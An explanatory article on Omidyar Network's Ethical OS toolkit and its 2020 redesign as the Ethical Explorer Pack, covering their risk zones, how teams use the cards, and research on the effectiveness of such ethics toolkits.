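# Omidyar Network's Ethical Explorer Pack and Later Tools for Responsible Product Design

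## Where did the Ethical Explorer Pack come from?

The Ethical Explorer Pack is a free set of cards with a guidebook. It helps people at technology companies notice and discuss the harm their products might do. Omidyar Network, an investment firm in Silicon Valley, released it on 15 July 2020. The pack is an ethics toolkit, a set of prompts and exercises for finding ethical problems in one's own work. Several such toolkits appeared around 2018, and the pack is the second version of one of them, Ethical OS (short for Ethical Operating System).

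### Omidyar Network and its Lab

Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam established Omidyar Network in 2004. It describes itself as a philanthropic investment firm. It invests in for-profit companies and makes grants to nonprofits. In *How is Omidyar Network Evolving to Meet Today's Challenges?*, its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, put its commitments at $1.3 billion across more than 700 organizations.

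By the summer of 2018 Omidyar Network had set up a Tech and Society Solutions Lab under Paula Goldman, who had previously led the firm's work on impact investing. The firm described the Lab's purpose as helping technologists prevent, mitigate and correct the social downsides of what they build. The Lab backed several projects, including Ethical OS, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, and the Center for Humane Technology, which former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris had co-founded. According to the Markkula Center's *Ethics in Tech* (2018), the center used an Omidyar Network grant to produce its own ethics materials for technology companies and released them six days before Ethical OS came out.

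Learning Guild's *Ethics Toolkit Aims to Forestall Harms, Abuses of Technology* describes technology companies as having by then faced months of criticism over security breaches and lax privacy. Sarah Drinkwater, a director at the Lab, had previously run Google's start-up space in London. Shortly before the release of Ethical OS, she wrote in *We shape our technology; then technology shapes us* about declining attention spans, data that reflected the worst human biases, and digital illiteracy that made inequality worse.

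Drinkwater did not believe that bad intentions lay behind most of these products. She wrote that many of the problems had been unthinkable a few years earlier. Technical students often finished their education without spending any time on ethical dilemmas, and product teams had no practical routine for asking the right questions before they settled on a course. If she was right about these causes, a good list of questions is a sensible remedy, but it does little to change how companies make money and who funds them, which she also named as a cause in the same essay. Start-ups that wanted to grow still had to raise venture capital, and she wanted the industry to explore business models that did not depend on advertising and monthly user counts.

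### What Ethical OS contained

The Lab's partner was the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit in Palo Alto that had spent fifty years helping organizations think about long-range change. *Constructing the Future of Social Work Tech Habits of Mind* (Bibbs, Wolfe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examines the toolkit for possible use in social work. It credits the design to Jane McGonigal, the institute's director of game research; Samuel Woolley, the institute's specialist in disinformation; and Raina Kumra, an entrepreneur in residence at the Lab.

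The two organizations released Ethical OS on 7 August 2018, with a subtitle about how not to regret the things you will build. It was a deck of 78 slides, according to Explore AI Ethics' *Ethical OS Toolkit* (2018). OECD OPSI (2018), the OECD's observatory for public-sector innovation, lists it under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone share and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes.

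According to the case study *Ethical OS Toolkit*, the designers started from a rule of thumb that big technological disruptions take about ten years. In that time, Facebook went from one user to a billion, and Uber went from its first driver to its stock-market listing. Public scrutiny tends to come at the end of the ten years, when the product has already scaled, and the designers wanted it at the beginning. *Designing an Ethical Operating System*, from the Institute for the Future, reports McGonigal's warning that the alternative was a long period of "Post-Traumatic Innovation", in which companies solve the problems of the past and fail to prevent those of the future. But Facebook and Uber are runaway successes, and a founder with forty users can't know whether her product will become one, so the toolkit required a lot of imagination from people who might never need it.

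The first part of the Ethical OS Toolkit, which preceded the Ethical Explorer Pack, consisted of fourteen short scenarios called "Risky Futures", each built on a technology that was already spreading. People who make technology mostly think about the problem they are trying to solve and seldom about the problems they might create, and the scenarios were meant to change that. In one of them, bots imitate a target's friends to spread propaganda. A team building a messaging app could read it and consider how easily somebody might do the same thing on its own service.

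The second part was a checklist of 21 questions in eight "risk zones". The table names the zones, and the summaries are based on the descriptions by Bibbs and colleagues and the sample questions in *EthicalOS*, a note on the launch by the law firm Foley Hoag.

| Risk zone | What a team had to consider |
| --- | --- |
| Truth, Disinformation, and Propaganda | How people could attack or distort the information the product carries |
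| Addiction and the Dopamine Economy | Effects on attention and well-being, and whether the design could encourage moderate use |
| Economic and Asset Inequalities | Who gets access, who profits, and whose jobs might go |
| Machine Ethics and Algorithmic Biases | Bias in data and algorithms, and who answers for it when an algorithm misjudges somebody |
| Surveillance State | How a government or army could turn the product on citizens, and what stored data could do to people's prospects later |
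| Data Control and Monetization | Which data the company collects, whether it needs them, and who buys them |
| Implicit Trust and User Understanding | Whether users have clear rights and terms of service they can actually read |
| Hateful and Criminal Actors | How people could use the product for harassment, hatred or crime |

Users were advised to go through all 21 questions, including those that looked irrelevant. The case study *Ethical OS Toolkit* uses the example of a drone company, which has probably thought about privacy and weapons. It may have thought less about life in a society where drones are everywhere, or about what an authoritarian government would do with them.

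The third part consisted of seven "future-proofing strategies" that companies, investors, governments and the public could pursue together. One was a scheme to reward "ethical bounty hunters". Software companies already pay outside hackers who report security flaws, and they would also pay outsiders who spotted a social risk in a new product, such as a danger to mental health or to democracy. Goldman said industry standards for security risk had inspired the toolkit as a whole. The comparison with security is limited, because an engineer can usually reproduce a security flaw and then fix it, while two reasonable people can look at the same app and disagree about whether it is addictive.

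In April 2019, the Institute for the Future and Stanford University's design school invited 27 students and alumni to a two-and-a-half-hour class on the material. McGonigal went through the eight zones with real examples of each. Participants then applied the checklist to a technology, ideally one they were designing, and voted on which zone was most urgent. Disinformation and data control got the most votes. In the last exercise, small groups made advertisements for products suited to the futures in four of the fourteen scenarios. One group advertised a personal virtual bodyguard against online hatred. Another advertised a service that would send a user's loved ones a recorded message of the user begging them to vote.

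### Pilots and reception

Nearly 20 technology companies, schools and start-ups were already trying the toolkit when it came out, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Techstars, which funds and mentors start-ups. Techstars partner Cody Simms said in Omidyar Network's release that helping founders foresee ethical trouble was critical to their success, and that he wanted Techstars' network of more than 1,500 start-ups to get ahead of such problems.

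Use of the toolkit spread through training. By early 2020, Juggernaut, an agency Kumra had founded, had taught more than 200 companies to apply the checklist, according to the case study *Ethical OS Toolkit*. The Institute for the Future had trained US mayors and people at the California state legislature, and more than 10,000 people had taken its series of online courses centered on the toolkit. These figures measure reach and come from the organizations that did the training.

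Early reviews were mostly positive. As an example, Bibbs and colleagues cite A. Pardes's *WIRED* article "Silicon Valley writes a playbook to help avert ethical disasters", published on the day of the launch. The software consultancy Thoughtworks keeps a running guide to tools it thinks developers should know about. Thoughtworks reported good feedback in *Ethical OS* (2019) and listed the toolkit under "Assess".

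The blog Coyote Communications loved the guide in November 2018 and wanted it at every hackathon, but found it inexcusable that the section on inequality never mentioned accessibility for people with disabilities. A later edition could fix that omission, but Sara M. Watson raised a more fundamental objection. In *Industry efforts aren’t about to disrupt tech’s ethics problem*, Watson (2019) treated Ethical OS as a sign that the industry was trying to correct its own course, and said of such efforts that "They just can't build the future alone." Four years later, Bibbs and colleagues took a similar view, judging that the toolkit seemed practical but that its authors' position as insiders might limit it. Omidyar Network could not fully answer this objection by redesigning the toolkit, because the redesign would still be its own work.

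### Why Omidyar Network replaced it

Goldman left before the second version to become the first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer at Salesforce, the business-software company. She started on 7 January 2019, five months after the release of Ethical OS. Drinkwater became the public voice of the work. She moved from London to San Francisco in January 2020 to serve as Omidyar Network's director of beneficial technology.

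Her case for the new version rested on the view that much of the change the industry needed would be "driven by those who work within tech", by people who spoke up, pushed back and designed better products. Drinkwater (2020) set out this view four weeks before the pack came out, in *Why we’re investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker*. She argued that market incentives had nudged companies toward products that were causing real harm, and that the dominant platforms had responded inadequately. Tech workers who wanted to change this needed education, practical tools such as Ethical OS, role models, places to meet and help with organizing. Omidyar Network would also keep trying to hold executives and governments to account, and she told the journalist Nona Tepper that the biggest companies needed clear regulation (Tepper, 2020, *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide*).

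The contrast with 2018 is only partial, because Ethical OS was already meant for tech workers as well as leaders. It included questions for company boards, and Juggernaut ran workshops for companies in venture investors' portfolios. The release also named product managers and engineers as users from the start, and McGonigal hoped to engage tens of thousands of tech workers. Omidyar Network's *The Tech We Want* dates the firm's funding of "the rise of the responsible tech worker" to 2018. The firm seems to have concluded that the first toolkit did not suit the people it most wanted to reach.

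One difficulty was tone, because the debate about responsible technology had gone on in what Drinkwater called "quite an academic space", where people in the industry found it hard to see themselves. She told Tepper that people often felt they needed a doctorate to discuss subjects like addiction or exclusion. The other difficulty was the workplace. Drinkwater (2020), in *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack*, observed that not every company welcomes open discussion of its business decisions, and that leading one can be intimidating even at companies that do. Unlike a board member, a junior designer who wants to discuss surveillance can't simply put it on the agenda and has to persuade people first, so the new guidebook would need advice on winning support as well as questions to ask.

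Omidyar Network gave the redesign to Artefact, a design firm that had made its own ethics tool, the Tarot Cards of Tech. According to Artefact's *The Ethical Explorer Pack*, the brief was to turn the Ethical OS document into something that technology designers would be excited to use and promote. Artefact began with research among dozens of product owners, designers, educators and subject-matter experts. In Cool Hunting's *Omidyar Network + Artefact’s “The Ethical Explorer Pack” Tech Toolkit*, Artefact's design director, Hannah Hoffman, said these people wanted a tool that would fit whatever time they had, from a quick provocation in a morning stand-up to a longer effort to get a whole team to agree on how to approach a new feature. Cards suit both uses, while a 78-slide deck suits the longer one much better than the quick one.

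Artefact also moved away from the dread that the 2018 scenarios had relied on. Hoffman's team presented the risks as hazards an explorer meets in the wild, with bright illustrations and encouraging language, because people doing this work in fast-moving companies already found it a struggle.

The pack kept six of the eight risk zones but shortened their names. Exclusion and Outsized Power replaced the zones on economic inequality and user understanding. Drinkwater expected exclusion to resonate most because of that summer's racial justice protests. She also had a personal reason to care about exclusion. She told Tepper that her son has one hand and that almost none of the products she uses work for him.

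The pack was meant for workers at start-ups and small to mid-sized technology companies, although Drinkwater said people who tested it thought it could work elsewhere too. That choice fits the old argument about ten-year runways, since a small company can still change its product easily. It also left out the companies that Drinkwater held most responsible for the harm. Her test of success was modest compared with the ambitions of 2018. She wanted well-meaning engineers and product managers who had never thought about these matters to pick up the pack and start asking questions.

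## What is in the pack, and how does a team use it?

Drinkwater's announcement lists the pack's contents as eight Tech Risk Zone cards, one blank card, a booklet called the Field Guide and, in the printed kit only, stickers. Each Tech Risk Zone is one kind of harm a product might cause. People who download the pack print the sheets and fold them into cards themselves.

The cards contain the questions, and the Field Guide, a short booklet, suggests what to do with them. Thoughtworks' *Responsible tech playbook* (2021) reproduces the guide's contents page, which lists a tour of the risk zones from page 4, activities from page 6, a chapter called "Finding Allies" from page 12 and a closing chapter from page 16. Artefact counts five activities for groups and individuals. A group can use them to build habits for future work. Somebody working alone can use them to review past decisions, so a designer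 whose colleagues aren't interested yet can start with a product she has already shipped.

### The eight zones

Each zone has a guiding question, which Hoffman listed for Cool Hunting. The last column gives the nearest heading in Ethical OS.

| Tech Risk Zone | Guiding question | Ethical OS counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance | How will we protect privacy? | Surveillance State |
| Disinformation | How will we promote truth? | Truth, Disinformation, and Propaganda |
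| Algorithmic Bias | How will we promote fairness? | Machine Ethics and Algorithmic Biases |
| Addiction | How will we promote healthier behaviors? | Addiction and the Dopamine Economy |
| Data Control | How will we enable transparency? | Data Control and Monetization |
| Bad Actors | How will we promote civility? | Hateful and Criminal Actors |
| Exclusion | How will we enable equity? | New heading; overlaps with Economic and Asset Inequalities |
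| Outsized Power | How will we promote choice? | New heading |

The new headings still cover some of the old topics. A team can use Exclusion to discuss who gets access to a product, and Data Control to discuss whether users understand what they agreed to, since the Data Control question is about transparency. Outsized Power fits the pack's intended users least well, because a start-up with a few hundred customers has hardly any power to abuse. Drinkwater told Tepper that she thought scale and size were the source of many of the industry's problems, so the card makes most sense as a question about what the company would become if it succeeded.

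All eight guiding questions begin with "How will we" and name something good to aim for. This fits Artefact's wish to encourage people, and a colleague is probably less defensive about "How will we protect privacy?" than about a question that suggests he is spying on somebody. But the wording also implies that the team will build the product, so anyone who thinks the company should drop a feature has to raise that possibility themselves.

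The more specific prompts are on the backs of the cards, and Artefact sorts them into three types. Some help a team work out where it stands now, some help it anticipate risk, and some are about leading the way toward "radical change". A team using the Surveillance card for a photo app would start with the facts, such as whether the app stores where each picture was taken. It would then consider who could misuse those records, and finally whether it could offer something much more private than its competitors do. This order is useful because engineers who argue about a risk often disagree about what the software currently does.

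The blank card is for a risk that the other eight miss. A team could use it for environmental harm, since none of the zones deals with energy use or waste. Artefact's earlier Tarot Cards of Tech do include a Mother Nature card, about how a product would change if the environment were the client.

### Surveillance, algorithmic bias and disinformation

Surveillance means monitoring where people go, what they do or whom they talk to, usually without their free agreement. Thoughtworks' *Ethical Explorer* (2021) quotes one prompt on the subject: "can someone use our product or service to track or identify other users?" The 2018 checklist dealt mainly with governments and armies, but "someone" also covers a jealous ex-partner, an employer, or a company employee with access to the database.

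The prompt covers outside firms too. Mozilla Foundation's *Tell Etsy, Reddit, Tinder & Duolingo* is a petition asking websites to block SocialNet, a ShadowDragon product that Mozilla considers a mass surveillance tool. Mozilla chose 30 companies to press, partly based on how sensitive their users' information was, including location and immigration status. The designers of a language-learning app could easily answer the prompt with a quick no, because their app isn't a surveillance product in any ordinary sense. The prompt works only if someone on the team thinks of outsiders who collect users' publicly visible information. It also leaves the team to decide how much tracking is acceptable, since many people want their families to know where they are.

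Algorithmic bias is harder to see from inside a team. In the classroom lesson *What principles should guide ethical use of AI*, Matilla and Mah define it as repeatable errors by an AI system that create unfair outcomes and favor some groups over others. In one well-known case, the news organization ProPublica reported bias in software used across the United States to predict who will commit crimes. According to Thoughtworks, the pack's prompts come mostly from Ethical OS. By answering Ethical OS's questions about data and accountability, a team can find that its hiring tool has learned from ten years of the company's own hiring, or that nobody handles appeals.

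A team can't settle what fairness is by asking such questions. Suppose that 80 out of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, and 50 out of 100 from another. A lender with perfect foresight would make no mistakes, but it would approve 80 people from the first group and 50 from the second. To make the rates equal, it would have to refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who won't. Accurate lending and equal approval rates can each be called fair, and the team has to choose between them. It also needs data and software to measure what its system does. For this, Thoughtworks points to programs such as Fairlearn, which helps developers find and reduce unfairness in a model.

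Disinformation is false information spread on purpose, whereas misinformation also includes honest mistakes. The guiding question, how the team will promote truth, is the broadest of the three and is most useful when a team applies it to one function at a time. In a messaging app, that might be the button that forwards a message to many people at once, which spreads false rumors as easily as true warnings.

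The answers also go out of date. Thoughtworks' *Responsible Technology Playbook* (2023), a later edition for the United Nations, warns that large language models can be used to generate false material at scale. A team that decided in 2020 that nobody would bother to write thousands of fake reviews for its small marketplace should ask again, because a language model can now write them for almost nothing.

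Promoting truth can conflict with protecting privacy. To find false claims in private messages, a company has to inspect the messages, which should concern anyone using the Surveillance card. The pack puts truth and privacy on separate cards, so a team that picks only one could miss the conflict. For such cases, Thoughtworks suggests a technique called polarity thinking, in which a group works out how to manage the tension between two values instead of looking for the one right value.

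### Finding allies

Before a team can do any of this, someone has to bring colleagues together. Artefact and Omidyar Network ran a webinar on this problem. Artefact's *Advocating for responsible tech in your organization*, which describes the webinar, acknowledges that product teams are very reluctant to slow down when a launch is at stake. The Field Guide has four pages on finding allies, and it also includes ideas for starting conversations and tips for winning support inside the organization.

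The makers generally advised teams to start small. Drinkwater told Cool Hunting that the pack shows people how to find common ground and empower their team "one conversation at a time". In her interview with Tepper, she compared responsible tech to a muscle that grows with practice, and thought it absurd to expect one conversation to be enough for a subject like addiction.

Drinkwater also had a business case that a worker could make to a skeptical manager. She told Tepper that boards, journalists and job candidates would all ask about a company's values, and she thought the risk of losing talented people was an especially good way to start the conversation. Customers were asking too. She gave the example of Dumpling, a grocery-delivery company she intended to use because it promised to treat its shoppers well.

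This argument is probably the right one to start with, but it only works for harms that outsiders can see. A customer who worries about delivery workers can choose Dumpling, but if she doesn't know that other messaging apps keep her location history, she has no reason to choose the one that deletes it. The argument is weaker still when the harm is profitable, as when an app earns more the longer people are unable to put it down. An employee who raises the Addiction card at such a company needs allies with some authority over revenue.

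### A session in six steps

The most detailed published procedure for using the cards is in the 2021 playbook from Thoughtworks. It recommends a group of two or more people from different disciplines, with senior people present in the early stages of a project. The session has six steps:

1. Everyone goes through the cards alone, then tells the group about a product that carries one or more of the risks.
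2. The group considers which zones its own product could fall under and picks up to three.
3. Starting with the top zone or zones, people brainstorm from the prompts on the backs of the cards.
4. They discuss how the results could affect the product over time, and which would do the most damage.
5. They set priorities by dot voting, in which each person puts a few dots next to the issues that matter most. Thoughtworks suggests voting on which issue has the most detrimental effects and which is easier to change.
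6. They brainstorm ways to mitigate the top issues and the steps toward doing so.

Thoughtworks allows one to two hours for each Ethical Explorer activity, compared with two to four hours for three to five zones of Ethical OS. If the short Ethical OS session covers three zones and the long one covers five, each zone gets 40 to 48 minutes. A team that covers three Ethical Explorer cards in one session has 20 to 40 minutes for each, minus time for the warm-up and the vote. To discuss each zone as carefully, the team would do better to brainstorm on one and return to the others later.

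Dot voting is quick and gives quiet people as much say as talkative ones, but rank can still influence the vote. Elsayed-Ali (2023), in research on a similar deck of question cards, points out that organizational hierarchies affect how groups interact. A junior engineer who sees her manager place a dot may well put hers beside it. An easy fix is to have everyone choose silently and reveal their votes at the same time.

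More elaborate scoring isn't obviously better. The same playbook covers failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team scores each possible failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. In its worked example, an algorithm that raises somebody's interest rate scores 5 × 3 × 1 = 15, while one that recommends a car advertisement to a person who doesn't drive scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. The method therefore ranks the pointless advertisement as twice as urgent as the higher interest rate, a mistake that people voting with dots would be unlikely to make.

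The bigger gap in the six steps is that none of them makes anyone responsible for the fixes. Other methods in the playbook do. The Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, for example, has teams name a person for every action, and Thoughtworks tells teams that model security threats to add the resulting work directly to their list of upcoming tasks. Teams using the pack would benefit from doing both.

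### An invented example

The following team and its votes are invented. Five people work on a messaging app: a product manager, a designer, two engineers and a customer-support specialist. They plan to let users share their live location in a chat, and they set aside two hours before anyone writes code.

Each team member reads the cards individually. In the warm-up, one engineer mentions a mapping tool that revealed sensitive locations. Each person then votes for three zones. Surveillance gets five votes, Data Control four, Bad Actors three, Exclusion two and Addiction one. The team keeps the top three and spends this session on Surveillance.

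Somebody reads out the prompt about tracking other users. The answer is yes, since the feature is meant for tracking, but the prompt becomes useful when the support specialist asks who would be doing the tracking and whether the other person would know. Within half an hour the team has put four problems on the wall. When they discuss effects over time, the engineers realize that the stored history gets more dangerous every week, because a month of location data shows where somebody sleeps, works and worships.

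Each person votes with two dots for the most harmful problems and two for the easiest to change, placing at most one dot on a problem in each round.

| Problem | Most harmful | Easiest to change | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The server keeps a history of every position | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sharing stays on after the user has forgotten it | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A controlling partner makes somebody share, or secretly turns sharing on | 5 | 0 | 5 |
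| Anyone who joins a group chat later can see its members' locations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the team simply added up the dots and fixed the top two, it would ignore the one problem that all five people consider among the most harmful. That is a good reason to keep the two counts apart. The team decides to work on the top three problems and makes four design changes:

- The server holds only the latest position and deletes it when sharing ends.
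- Sharing stops after one hour unless the user renews it.
- A notice stays on the sharer's screen for as long as sharing is on, so nobody can turn it on secretly.
- A user who stops sharing appears to the other person as having lost signal, so that stopping doesn't provoke a confrontation.

The team assigns each change an owner. The designer isn't sure about the last one, because a friend waiting for somebody to get home safely could mistake a lost signal for an emergency. None of the five knows much about domestic abuse. The other limit Elsayed-Ali identifies with such cards is that a team may lack the knowledge or experience to engage with some questions on its own. The support specialist agrees to consult an organization that works with victims before the launch.

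The group-chat problem got two votes and has to wait. That could be a mistake, because nobody in the room had ever been followed home by a stranger from a group chat, and someone who had might have argued for it and changed the result. Thoughtworks warns in its playbook that tools of this kind supply a method and some questions, but the team still has to bring in a range of viewpoints, including those of ethics experts.

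### Are the prompts too simple or too broad?

In *WIRED*, Arielle Pardes complained that some of the pack's prompts were elementary and others too broad. Drinkwater replied that people were still not asking these questions early enough or often enough.

Her reply works well against the first half of the complaint. Any engineer could have thought of the tracking prompt, but a team can know a question and still not discuss it until a journalist asks about it. In the invented example, deleting old positions takes almost no work because no database exists yet. A year later, other features might depend on the history and would have to be rebuilt. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) makes this case in its summary of the *WIRED* article, which compares ethics to cybersecurity and puts the cost of early discussion at orders of magnitude less. It gives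 no measurements for ethics, and the saving must vary a lot, since a default setting is easy to change at almost any time and what the company sells is hard to change even at the start.

The more serious problem is that the questions are broad. A team that asks every month how it will promote truth can give the same vague answer each time. Drinkwater saw the cards as a way to help tech workers recognize and question their own decisions, not as instructions. A deck meant for both dating apps and payroll services could hardly do more, so before the meeting somebody has to turn the general question into one about a particular button or database. Push Conference's *The Ethical Explorer* describes a session in which Drinkwater helped with that step in person. After a walkthrough of the pack, designers and engineers applied it to their own products. A team that downloads the cards has to rely on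 the Field Guide and whoever is willing to run the meeting.

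## Who received the pack, and is there evidence that it works?

Anyone could download the pack or order a printed kit for free. In the launch announcement, Drinkwater asked users to show their support under the hashtag #EthicalExplorer. Built In, a site for technology workers, published Tepper's interview with her five days after the release. *WIRED* and the design magazine Cool Hunting also covered the pack.

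The only public distribution figure seems to be a remark in Cool Hunting that "thousands have downloaded it or ordered a copy". The article is undated, but Drinkwater mentions being in the midst of a pandemic, so the figure is probably an early one. The number of people who used the cards could be well below the number of copies, because people can download a free file and never use it, or somewhat above it, because a whole team can share one printed kit. The figures for Ethical OS were a little better as a measure of use, since the 10,000 people who took the Institute for the Future's courses had at least spent some time on it. Counting posts under the hashtag wouldn't help much, because workers whose employers dislike these discussions have good reason not to post about them.

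Some of the people who heard about the pack were probably already convinced of the need for responsible tech, and so were not the newcomers Drinkwater most wanted to reach. Artefact's *Advocating Responsible Tech* lists resources that attendees shared during her webinar with Hoffman, including a toolkit for circular design, a field guide to equity-centered community design and another organization's guide to responsible tech.

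The launch announcement was still on Omidyar Network's website in August 2026. The pack has a separate site, and Thoughtworks sent readers there to download it in 2021 and 2023. It is unconfirmed whether that site still works or whether anyone still mails printed kits.

### Who has used it?

It takes separate evidence to show that people use the pack, that it improves their discussions and that it changes their products, because evidence for one does little to establish the others.

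The best-documented user is Thoughtworks. In April 2021, Thoughtworks (2021) listed the pack under "Trial" in its running guide to tools, one level above "Assess", the rating it gave Ethical OS in 2019. Its staff had tried the cards and reported "some productive conversations". This is better evidence than a download count, because it comes from people who used the pack at work. But Thoughtworks didn't say how many teams took part, what they discussed or whether anybody built anything differently as a result. The pack's absence from the current edition of the guide doesn't count against it, because Thoughtworks says it has no time to keep reviewing entries from earlier editions.

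In its August 2021 playbook, Thoughtworks named the pack as one of three tools for teams unsure where to start. The others were Artefact's Tarot Cards of Tech and Consequence Scanning, a workshop format from the British think tank Doteveryone. The company thought the pack came with more guidance on how to apply it than Ethical OS did, and liked the pack's imagery.

The 2023 playbook for the United Nations also includes the pack, although the heading mistakenly credits the Open Data Institute and the entry names Omidyar Network and Artefact only at the end. The assessment by Thoughtworks is the same as in 2021 except that "a good rounding" is corrected to "a good grounding", so it adds no new experience with the cards. Both playbooks carry a notice that including a tool is not an endorsement, and inclusion in the UN edition doesn't show that any UN team has used the pack.

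Designers and engineers also used the cards at Drinkwater's Push Conference session. In online teaching, the old toolkit may have stayed in use longer than the pack that replaced it. Class Central's *Tech Ethics* gives the syllabus of a LinkedIn Learning course that covers all eight risk zones under their 2018 names, though the course could be older than the pack.

No company seems to have publicly described a product that it changed because of the pack, and no evaluation of the pack seems to have been published. *Omidyar Network*, the design firm Artefact's case study of the project, presents the pack itself under "The Outcome". That is normal for a design portfolio, but it means the case for the pack has to rest on studies of similar tools.

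### A study of a similar deck

The closest of these concerns another deck of question cards. In *The Moral-IT Deck*, Urquhart and Craigon (2021) tested 52 cards they had designed, with suits for ethics, law, privacy and security. Most cards ask how "your technology" deals with some principle. The aces are more provocative, and one asks for the most embarrassing thing about the technology.

Twenty people took part in five workshops, which lasted two and a half hours on average. Four of the groups consisted of academics who were developing a technology together, such as a smart transportation system. The fifth brought together people from the finance, software and human-resources industries. Each group worked through the same steps on a large board:

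1. It described its technology and named one main ethical risk.
2. It picked about five cards associated with that risk and ranked them by importance.
3. It proposed safeguards, using more cards or sticky notes.
4. It wrote down what could get in the way of each safeguard, such as legal or technical barriers.

Urquhart and Craigon ran and recorded the sessions, looked for themes in the transcripts, and concluded that the cards "level the playing field" in a discussion. Groups commonly dealt the deck out among themselves, so each person had to explain cards that the others hadn't read. In the industry group, one participant argued that bias mattered more than autonomy, and the others gave way, one saying she had "trumped us". This is encouraging given Elsayed-Ali's warning about hierarchy, especially as one of the academic groups ranged from postdoctoral researchers to full professors. But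 a research workshop involves less pressure than a product meeting, and the facilitators may have helped.

The study also partly answers the complaint that prompts like these are too broad. Three groups chose a card about privacy in public, and each applied it to a different problem. One discussed consent when a device records passers-by. Another worried about what an insurer could do with the movements of the cars it tracks. The third was designing digital gifts, and realized that somebody might open an embarrassing one in front of strangers. A card narrow enough to suit one of these groups would not have helped the other two. All three groups included people who knew the technology well enough to make the question specific.

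The evidence on products is much weaker. One group was building a camera system that reads people's emotions and wanted users to understand that it didn't store pictures. The group considered showing the data as a liquid that fills and empties a container, then worried that this would be a "parlour trick" that misrepresented the system, and didn't settle the matter. Urquhart and Craigon think such issues would probably have gone unconsidered without the cards and the board. But they had no comparison group, and the same colleagues might have raised the same worry in two and a half hours with a facilitator and blank paper. The participants filled in questionnaires before and after the workshops, but the published analysis relies on the conversations. The researchers also didn't check what happened to the technologies afterward.

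These findings may carry over to the pack because both decks put open questions on cards that people can deal out, sort and argue over, which seems to be what got everyone talking. The pack has eight topics instead of 52, so it is quicker to use but more likely to miss something. It also comes without a researcher to run the meeting. Urquhart and Craigon expected that groups without a facilitator would need a rulebook with suggested ways to play, which is roughly what the Field Guide is. At most, the evidence suggests that the pack probably helps a willing team have a better discussion.

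Research on other tools suggests the same thing. Karen Boyd studied datasheets, documents that describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. According to the title of her 2021 paper, they help engineers "notice and understand" ethical issues in training data. The pack's main purpose is also to help people notice ethical issues.

A more recent tool for engineering students, the Digital Ethics Canvas, has questions on welfare, fairness, autonomy, privacy and sustainability. EPFL, the Swiss university that developed it, says in *A visual tool for assessing ethical risks* that earlier research shows novice engineers struggle to identify risks, decide which matter most and design remedies. The canvas therefore has students add possible remedies and evaluate them alongside the risks. In a 2025 conference paper, Berney and colleagues presented a canvas of this kind as a way to reduce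 "ethical blindness" in digital projects. EPFL gives no figures on how well the tool works. If EPFL is right about novices, the pack's cards are better at helping them identify risks than at helping them rank risks or design remedies, and a team of beginners would need help with those later steps.

### Do toolkits help with workplace power?

People in Urquhart and Craigon's industry group worried that if their company paid for more ethical technology, a less scrupulous competitor could enter the same market without the expense. No card could remove that worry, and even an excellent discussion changes a product only if somebody with authority accepts the cost.

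Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined how AI ethics toolkits deal with this side of the work. They analyzed the text of the toolkits and did not watch teams use the toolkits. In May and June 2021, they collected candidate toolkits from recent research papers and from Google searches for phrases a practitioner might type, such as "AI ethics toolkit" and "ethics design toolkit". They found 57 and dropped 30.

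| Reason for dropping a toolkit | Number |
| --- | --- |
| It seemed to be little used | 7 |
| It dealt with systems other than AI | 5 |
| It mainly offered information or advocacy | 5 |
| Its makers designed it for classrooms | 4 |
| The researchers couldn't get enough information, for example because of a paywall | 4 |
| It focused on professional education | 2 |
| It was primarily an academic research paper | 2 |
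| It was not in English | 1 |

The researchers had no direct figures on use either, so they estimated it from search rankings, practitioners' lists of resources and contributions to open-source code. They sought a varied sample rather than a representative one. Technology companies made or helped make 16 of the remaining 27 toolkits. Eleven included open-source code, and only two were decks of cards.

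The researchers first coded each toolkit for its creator, intended audience, goals and the stages of building a machine-learning system it mentioned. Then each of them closely read a third of the toolkits. They looked at the language about values and ethics, what the toolkit said about users and other affected people, what work its guidance required, and what it said about the organization where that work would happen. They put the relevant passages on an online whiteboard and grouped them into themes together.

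Wong and colleagues found that the toolkits mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when they described fairness as both a technical and a social problem. Many recommended consulting people outside the company, but few explained how to find those people or what to do with their answers. The reasons given for doing this work included preventing harm to the public, reducing risk to the company and benefiting the business. Almost none of the toolkits discussed ethical theory.

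Wong and colleagues found that many of the 27 toolkits assumed someone would notice a problem, the team would discuss it and the design would then change. The toolkits offered little on how discussion would lead to that change. For example, cards from the design firm IDEO tell team members to raise a "Pause flag" whenever a feature doesn't feel human-centered. That is good advice if a manager respects the flag, but Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which pressure to ship products quickly discouraged people from raising concerns at all. Only one toolkit, Design Ethically, provided resources for workplace organizing. It was also the only one made by an individual tech worker.

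Neither Ethical OS nor the pack was among the 27, so the criticism has to be tested against the pack separately. The part about technical work hardly applies, because a support specialist can use the cards as easily as an engineer. But the six-step session that Thoughtworks recommends includes no one whom the product might hurt, so the part about outsiders applies rather well.

The pack does better on power than most of the toolkits in the study. Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits help people argue for ethical work to their leaders and ask for the time and money to do it. The Field Guide's advice on winning support is at least a start. They also warn that arguing in business terms can let business priorities take over, which is a risk with Drinkwater's argument about losing talented staff.

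Yet the Field Guide's chapter on finding allies also resembles something Wong and colleagues criticize. IDEO's cards reassure the user that somebody else on the team is probably having similar thoughts. Wong and colleagues object that this depends on the team being able to agree, and gives little support to a person whose views differ from everyone else's. Allies make it easier for that person to disagree in a meeting, but they help less when a manager listens to them all and says no. Omidyar Network, Artefact and Thoughtworks all describe the Field Guide's advice on getting support, but none mentions advice on what to do after a refusal.

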